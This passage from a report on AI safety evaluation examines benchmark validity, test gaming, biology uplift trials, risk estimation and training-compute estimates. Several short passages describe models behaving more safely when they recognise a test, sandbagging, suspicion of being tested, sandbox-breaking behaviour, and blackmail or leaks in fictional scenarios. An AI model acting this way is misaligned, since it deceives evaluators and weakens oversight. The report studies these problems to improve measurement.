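The traits that BenchMIRT finds depend on which benchmarks go into it. Only BBQ and ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, deal mainly with prejudice, so the program had little chance of finding a separate trait for bias. All of the models also date from March 2025 or earlier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a different set of tests and found three factors instead of two.

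Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and decide which are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision) with the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

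Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, even though all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Benchmark designers can easily check for this problem by calculating the score of a program that has none of the relevant ability.

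The correlation between R-Judge scores and capability also depends on the metric. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified correlated at only 0.16.

Three of the agent benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm treats a failed attempt like a refusal, so a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent. Incompetence can't fully explain low harm scores, though, since Mistral Nemo did even worse than Llama 3.1 8B on science questions and was among the less safe models on AgentHarm.

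AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with scores on a separate jailbreak test after Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge. Both tests are meant to measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests that AgentHarm measures this compliance, but not that it measures safety in general.

Correlations from a handful of models can be misleading. Wang and colleagues' first seven models suggested a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of -0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The Future of Life Institute's tables have eight models, which is too few to establish whether two benchmarks measure the same thing.

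### When a link with capability is acceptable

A safety test can correlate with capability for good reasons. A model that doesn't know two medicines are dangerous together can't warn a patient about them, so a good test of medical safety should partly track medical knowledge. WMDP should have a strong negative correlation with capability, since more capable models tend to know more about dangerous subjects, though whether that knowledge would help someone build a weapon is a separate question. Ai2 says mixed signals don't necessarily mean a benchmark is flawed, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents.

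How much the correlation matters depends on what people use the score to show. A hospital that wants to know whether a new model makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the old one doesn't need to know why it improved. But if a developer claims that its safety work succeeded, an evaluator needs to know how much the score would have risen without that work.

One solution is to compare models of similar capability. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, differences between developers still accounted for over half of the remaining variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and about a third of the variation in whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The study included only a few models from each developer, but its results suggest that the tests provide information that capability scores don't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents,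 similarly found that safety training reduced vulnerability to attacks by more than growth in general capability would predict.

Correlations with capability can also change as new models come out. In Wang and colleagues' study, more capable models did worse in the blackmail and leak scenarios, with a correlation of -0.44 across 21 models. Adding newer models weakened the correlation to -0.16 across 40 models, though that change could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues' 2024 figures may therefore be a poor guide to today's models.

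### What does HELM Safety measure?

The Future of Life Institute uses HELM Safety as one of its proxies for current harms, so the benchmark's flaws can affect the grades it gives companies. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an October 2026 audit, Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked whether HELM Safety measures a single property they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. HELM's designers don't use this term, but they combine four of the benchmark's five tests into a harmfulness score that seems to describe much the same thing.

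The audit used HELM's results for 81 models, retrieved in June 2026. On three of the four tests, models passed 92% to 94% of the questions on average, so these tests barely distinguished the models. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67% on average, which left enough variation to analyse. Stewart and colleagues could use 398 of HarmBench's 400 questions: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with added context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges scored the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

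They first checked whether a single trait could explain which AI models passed which questions. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models with different numbers of traits to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. They measured the error with log-loss, the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability a statistical model gave to the actual result. Lower log-loss is better, and exp(-log-loss) gives the typical value of p.

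| Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, one for each type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Predictions were better with three traits than with one in all five random splits of the data. The researchers prefer three traits to seven because the three-trait version is much simpler and nearly as accurate. They are confident that one trait is too few, but not that three is the correct number.

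The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79. The copyright trait correlates less strongly with both, at 0.45 for direct requests and 0.60 for contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that this is because reproducing song lyrics depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, rather than on whether it recognises a harmful request. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions were much less closely linked to safety than its other questions.

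Because copyright makes up a quarter of the questions, models with the same score can differ widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests. Suppose one model passes 20% of the copyright questions and 95% of the others, while a second passes 95% of the copyright questions and 70% of the others. Both score 76%, but the second complies with six times as many of the dangerous requests.

HarmBench would probably come much closer to measuring a single tendency to refuse if it left out its copyright questions. On the full test, using three traits instead of one improved the log-loss by 0.064. Without the copyright questions, separating direct from contextual requests improved it by only 0.015. The one-trait models in the two comparisons differ slightly, so the improvements aren't exactly comparable.

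Stewart and colleagues also checked whether a model's developer affected its results on particular questions. If HarmBench measured only refusal, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given question. Their chances differed on 13 of the 398 questions. When they matched models separately on each type of request, only one question still showed a difference. Combining different behaviours into one score may have created most of the differences, but narrower matching can also hide real ones. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

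The results apply to HELM's version of HarmBench, not necessarily to the original, which uses a different scoring program. Any mistakes the two AI judges made would also affect them. But together with Ai2's findings, the results suggest that a company's place in the HELM Safety ranking depends heavily on two tests, one that partly measures reasoning and another that measures a mix of refusal and memorisation.

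The Future of Life Institute describes benchmark performance as a floor, not a comprehensive picture. It says benchmarks and reported incidents probably understate the scope of harm because they miss much of what is hard to measure, such as damage to education and people's loss of independent thinking. That is reasonable for harm overall, but a benchmark can still make an individual model look worse than it is. Gemini's zero on BBQ, for example, was probably a scoring fault.

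### How common are these problems?

Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks suggests that poor coverage is widespread. They sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative rather than exact.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Uses only a fixed set of data | 89% |
| Tests only known risks with predefined triggers | 81% |
| Relies mainly on pass-or-fail results | 79% |
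| Tests only single exchanges, not longer conversations | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an outside framework or standard | 38% |
| Documents its own blind spots | 34% |

Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their method. A single pass rate can therefore give an insult the same weight as instructions for a weapon.

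Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as proxies of proxies. Designers turn an abstract idea such as harm into a set of prompts, then reduce a model's answers to a number. Nobody has established how a toxicity score relates to the harm users experience, so halving the score may not halve the harm.

Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark, on mental health advice for American teenagers, shows that models with the same score can differ greatly in potential harm. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated potential harm is about 14 times greater, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate rests on rough assumptions about usage.

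McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, scored 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 ways of misleading users. Their method, BenchRisk, assigns each problem a severity and a likelihood, and awards points for precautions that reduce either. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 and earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk then converts the points to a score from 0 to 100 in each of five areas.

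| Benchmark | Average over five areas | Longevity |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 74 | 75 |
| BBQ | 49 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 38 | 0 |
| AIR-Bench | 34 | 4 |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 30 | 5 |

Of the 26 benchmarks, 24 scored 28 or less on longevity, which is how well a benchmark is protected against losing its value over time. HELM Safety includes both BBQ and Anthropic's prompts, and the Future of Life Institute also uses AIR-Bench.

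These scores measure precautions, not whether a benchmark predicts harm. They also depend on the scorers' judgement. When five of the researchers scored BBQ separately, their kappa was 0.53, which is moderate agreement. AILuminate's lead calls for some caution because at least one AILuminate author also worked on BenchRisk.

### When developers aim at the test

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen to a benchmark without any intent to cheat. Test questions may end up in training data taken from the internet, or a developer may try dozens of versions of a model and release the one with the best score.

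Suppose a model refuses 70% of the dangerous requests in a public test, and 70% of new requests of the same kind. After its developer trains it on the public test, it refuses 98% of those requests but only 75% of the new ones. Its score has risen by 28 points, but the behaviour the test is meant to measure has improved by only five. An evaluator can detect this gap by writing new requests and keeping them private.

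Mistakes in an answer key can also reveal when a model's score reflects familiarity with the benchmark, because a model that has learned the subject shouldn't reproduce them. Land and Bikel studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. On questions with a wrong label, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the questions in training, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the results don't show which.

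Publishing the scoring program carries a similar risk. McGregor and colleagues point out that if AILuminate's AI judge were public, a developer could use it to filter out every answer it would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score, even if the judge often missed harmful answers. AILuminate keeps its judge private for this reason, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Academic conferences, by contrast, usually encourage researchers to publish their data.

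Ai2 acknowledges a comparable risk with BenchMIRT. Someone could use it to find and remove the questions that best expose unsafe models, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

### When a model recognises the test

Private questions don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Its score is then a mixture of two kinds of behaviour:

score = r × s + (1 - r) × u

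Here r is the share of questions the model recognises as a test, s is how often it behaves safely on those, and u is how often it behaves safely on the rest. If it recognises 60% of the questions, and behaves safely on 98% of those and 80% of the rest, it scores 91%. If it never mistakes users' requests for tests, its failure rate in use will be 20%, more than double the 9% measured on the benchmark.

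A second model might behave exactly the same way but recognise only 20% of the questions. It would score 84%, seven points lower, even though the two models are equally safe in use.

In their sandbagging experiments, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told the models about the evaluation, so the results don't measure how often models recognise a test for themselves. An evaluator would need a good estimate of that rate, and of how models' behaviour changes when they do recognise a test, to correct a benchmark score.

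More realistic questions should make tests harder to recognise. Yu and colleagues recommend drawing them from genuine conversations between users and chatbots, although privacy limits access to these. User logs record how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. The industry developers interviewed by Li and colleagues said they used red-teaming, user logs and user feedback for their own evaluations instead of published safety benchmarks. The study had only five participants, so it can't show how common this is.

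## Do dangerous-capability tests predict what people can do with a model?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause serious harm. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. They want to know how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it, but nobody can safely observe that, so they use the test score as a proxy. Biology is the best subject for checking this proxy because researchers have measured both how well models answer laboratory questions and how much models of the same generation help people in a real laboratory.

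### What the question sets measure

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, in which experts got 21.1% of the 107 image-free questions right. The figure is low partly because the marking is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that a person or model has to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Even four statements allow 16 possible answers, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time at best.

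Models overtook the experts in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Until then, low scores had helped to rule out danger, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't coach someone through the work. Now that models score above the experts, the tests can no longer rule out danger in this way, and high scores don't show that the danger is real.

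Models still score well below the maximum on tests that are closer to a scientist's job. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. It marked each agent's choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. In September 2026 the best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They may have missed some of the others by making reasonable choices that differed from the laboratory's. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had not used it.

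### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial of what novices can do with AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly gave 76 of them access to the internet only, and the other 77 access to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models.

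Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols or teacher. Three core tasks modelled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was one researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

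The trial found no significant difference in success between people with AI models and people without them, but it could not rule out a large one. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people in the internet group, who had no AI models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the success rate without AI models is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with them of between 1.6% and 17%.

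The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Both p-values come from one-sided tests on one of several secondary outcomes, so they overstate the strength of the evidence. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

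After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks.

| Estimate | Success with AI divided by success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical new task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first two rows show opposite effects for the same outcome. The pooled model uses results from the tasks where AI seemed to help, which is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with similar tasks. Only nine people completed all the core tasks, too few to test that assumption. Novices using those AI models most likely got a modest benefit, and a benefit of more than about two and a half times looks unlikely.

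The trial provides little evidence about anyone else. It didn't include trained biologists, who could ask better questions and spot bad answers. The participants also had materials and equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain, and they didn't have to join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why did the questions and the laboratory give different answers?

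Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran the matching experiment with questions and computer-based problems. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with or without access to AI models from the same period. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

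A fourfold gain in accuracy and a 1.4-fold gain in laboratory success aren't measured on the same scale, but the difference is hard to dismiss. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that novices are bad at getting answers out of a model. On the written tests, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, and in the laboratory 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because novices still gained a great deal on the written tests. Those novices also started with a question written by an expert, while participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask.

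The reanalysis in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) supports a third explanation, that the models gave bad advice. For the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before doing any hands-on work. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces but only 12 finished the task, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%). Those 29 may also have been more able than the rest, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general.

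This matters for forecasting, because better models can fix bad advice but may do little to improve a person's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They think a new trial might find a larger effect. Nobody appears to have published one yet, so the only large laboratory result is for models more than a year old.

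### The lesson from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers call this kind of proxy a surrogate endpoint. It is a marker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that a trial measures because the outcome patients care about is too slow or too rare to measure directly. The best-known failure involved irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. People who had them were more likely to die, and doctors had drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo, and 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but caused deaths in another way.

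In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate. Once you know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell you nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the marker. The heart drugs did not meet this condition because two patients with equally steady heartbeats had different chances of survival if only one was taking the drug.

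For AI and biology, the treatment is access to a model, the marker is a person's score on the laboratory questions, and the outcome is success in the laboratory. If the criterion held, novices who reached an expert's score with AI help would do as well in the laboratory as experts with the same score. The trial included no experts, but trained virologists would surely complete the core tasks more than 5% of the time, so the question score almost certainly fails the criterion. A direct test would need both measurements on the same people, and the two studies used different participants.

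Developers usually want to know whether a new model that scores higher than the last one is also more dangerous. Scores can show this only if two models with the same score help people equally, even when one is better at reading photographs or at noticing that a beginner has misunderstood. The trial can't test this either, because participants could use all the models at once. Medical researchers would compare many trials to check whether treatments with a larger effect on the marker also had a larger effect on the outcome, but here there is only one trial.

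METR's post, by one of the trial's authors, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. The cost is not prohibitive: the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions (unrelated to LabBench). Time is a bigger problem, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial's outcome is also itself a surrogate, because producing a common laboratory virus with supplied materials is much quicker and less dangerous than the project it represents.

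### Turning scores into probabilities

When there are too few trials, evaluators ask experts to judge what a score implies. SaferAI, which also grades companies' safety frameworks, formalized this process in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The method breaks a harmful scenario into parameters, such as the chance that an attacker completes a particular step. The researchers match each parameter to an indicator, usually a benchmark, and pick tasks from it to represent five levels of capability. For each task, experts then estimate the parameter's value given a model that can do that task.

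The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first writes down a best guess and a confidence interval alone. The group then discusses everyone's answers, each expert estimates again, and the researchers combine the second set of estimates. Having experts estimate alone before the discussion stops a confident speaker from setting the number for everyone, and the interval is meant to reduce overconfidence. A scenario with 20 parameters and five levels needs 100 estimates from each expert per round, or 200 over both rounds.

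*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier workshop where experts tried the idea on one step of a cyberattack. They linked scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to a probability in a risk model. The researchers call this a preliminary demonstration and suggest using the results for indicative estimates of future models.

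SaferAI's later models of cyberattacks use language models as simulated experts alongside human ones. This saves a lot of time when a risk model needs hundreds of estimates. But simulated experts built on one language model share its errors, much as raters who use the same evidence do, so their intervals may be much too narrow. Testing their accuracy requires comparing their estimates with measured outcomes, because comparing them with human experts shows only how well they imitate people.

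### How the uncertainty multiplies

A chain of estimates can look precise while being very uncertain. The numbers below are invented. Each expert range runs from a third of the central estimate to three times that estimate, and should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 3.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt reaches laboratory work | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
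| Chance that the laboratory work succeeds | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that success leads to a large outbreak | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |

Multiplying the central estimates gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or a 0.1% chance of an outbreak each year. If the errors in the four factors are independent, they partly cancel. If they also follow a bell curve on a log scale, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3^√4 = 9 in either direction, which gives a 90% interval from about 0.01% to 0.9%.

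The errors may well be correlated, because an expert who overrates attackers at one step is likely to overrate them at the next. If all four errors point the same way, none cancel and the combined factor is 3⁴ = 81, which gives a range from 0.001% to 8%.

The average risk is also higher than the central estimate of 0.1% a year. Even if the errors are independent, it is about 0.24%, because the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones lower it. Someone comparing a safeguard's cost with the expected harm should use the average.

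If an AI model multiplies the chance of laboratory success by 1.32, the trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks, the central risk rises from 0.1% to 0.13%. The trial's interval for this multiplier, 0.69 to 2.35, is narrow compared with the other uncertainties, so it hardly widens the overall range. The relative effect of AI is therefore much better known than the absolute risk, as long as AI affects only that one step. But AI could also lead more people to try, or help them at earlier or later steps, which the trial didn't measure.

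### How far experts disagree

The trial gave a rare chance to score experts' predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks. They ran the survey before the results came out.

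| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off on both numbers, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their forecasts imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, about 1.3 times, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Which group did better depends on whether a risk model needs the success rate or the multiplier. The differences between groups are also uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

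Disagreement about the final harm was far wider. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. The middle half of the forecasts spanned a factor of 200, which is wider than the 90% interval in the invented chain when its errors are independent.

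Forecasters changed their estimates of the outbreak risk only slightly after learning the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates narrowed considerably, but some of that agreement may be conformity, because forecasters had also seen each other's estimates by then.

The survey also asked for conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how a future result would change the risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a simple chain like the one above, a fivefold rise in laboratory success would raise the risk fivefold. The smaller increase that forecasters gave would make sense if only about a third of the risk depended on novices' skill and the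 rest came from other sources, such as laboratory accidents and trained scientists, though medians from a divided group don't have to fit together this neatly. For an actual repeat in 2026, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices to succeed with AI.

### Deciding whether a model crosses a threshold

Developers have to make a decision about each new model long before anyone can settle these disagreements. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the higher biology threshold in its safety policy, which covers models that could help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

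Much of the evidence came from people working with the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results from Anthropic's report. Participants used the model on two research scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, though no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing research and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

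In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have done the task in the 16 hours allowed. There is reason to discount these answers, because participants are poor judges of what would have happened in the other group, which is why trials include one. In Active Site's trial, people in the internet group became more convinced over the eight weeks that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it did.

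Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross CB-2, but criticises how Anthropic decides. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and Anthropic then judges whether the new results cross the threshold, without having made clear which results would. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses and their usefulness will jump, and doubts that this method would give any warning.

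For example, suppose a project has six steps, and a team using a model succeeds at five of them 95% of the time and at the last one 5% of the time. The whole project succeeds 4% of the time. If a new model raises the success rate on the last step to 90%, the project succeeds 70% of the time. Tests of the first five steps would show no change, and the average over all six would rise from 80% to 94%, which looks like ordinary progress. The DNA assembly task had a similar bottleneck, where one wrong choice early on spoiled the work that followed. Evaluators are more likely to foresee a jump if they track the weakest step separately. For Mythos 5.2, that step seems to be judgement, which the feasibility score comes closest to measuring.

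Test scores may also become harder to interpret if models suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

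Anthropic supplements its threshold judgement with safeguards. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, and organisations that want to use the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for biology have to apply through a verification programme. Safeguards like these reduce the harm from a wrong judgement, but they also stop legitimate scientists. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 makes about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor without being less robust.

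METR's post argues that developers should build such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. It also points out that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a later trial finds a problem. A company can't take back published weights, so it needs stronger evidence before releasing them. In either case, a developer could answer part of Mowshowitz's criticism by stating, before it tests the next model, which results would count as crossing the threshold.

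## How do outside estimates compare with figures from inside the companies?

Outsiders seldom get to compare their estimates about an AI company with the company's own figures. They had a few chances in late 2026, and the clearest involved training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use this number to decide which models carry extra safety duties. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set it at 10²⁶, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Developers usually keep the number secret from competitors, so outsiders have to estimate it.

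### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the size of the model and its training data:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, a parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the number of operations.

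Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates like this on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic released new information in December 2026, Nesov revised the guess in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Putting both sets of inputs through the formula gives:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
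| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate fell by a factor of four, though neither input fell by more than half. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, an error in the parameter count also causes an error in the amount of data, so it affects the estimate twice.

The size of the revision gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the parameter count could be off by a factor of 1.44 in either direction (650 / 450) and the tokens per parameter by a factor of 2, and those errors are independent, the revised estimate ranges from about 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 2.0 × 10²⁶. The whole range is above the EU's threshold, but it is too wide to tell whether the model is above California's.

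The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed the training run achieves. Nesov's revised guess corresponds to about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format Nesov now assumes. For a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the formula gives 25,000 × 7.8 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if the number of chips were known exactly, the total could range from 3.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ for a run of 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation.

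The two results nearly match, but this doesn't confirm either, because Nesov's chip count and model size come from the same guess. One method can be used to check the other only when someone has separate evidence for each, such as a leaked parameter count and satellite pictures of a data centre. Utilisation is an especially weak input. Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute. A wrong assumption about the number format can also skew an estimate. Nesov earlier assumed a less precise format in which an H100 works twice as fast, which doubles the operations for the same chips and number of days.

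### What Anthropic disclosed

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some of the figures that outsiders had been guessing at. It reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that many of them used far less than 10²⁶. According to backslashN, McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The parameter formula normally covers only the first stage, pretraining, so including reinforcement learning in Anthropic's figure makes the overestimates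 look slightly worse.

Anthropic gave an upper limit for most models but no figure for any single one, so nobody can calculate a typical error as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did for benchmark scores. Nesov now thinks the Opus 4 models are probably under the limit, in which case the earlier guess was at least three times too high. Nesov also suspects that the larger Mythos and Fable models, and perhaps Opus 5.5, are exceptions that used more than 10²⁶.

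An earlier correction also lowered an outside estimate. In March 2025, the blogger Willison (2025) quoted a note that Ethan Mollick had added to an article on Claude 3.7 and Grok 3. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, which may have encouraged outsiders to guess high.

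Anthropic's figures about itself may be biased, since it has commercial reasons to look efficient. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to point out that the current threshold misses its own models.

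### Is compute still a useful proxy for risk?

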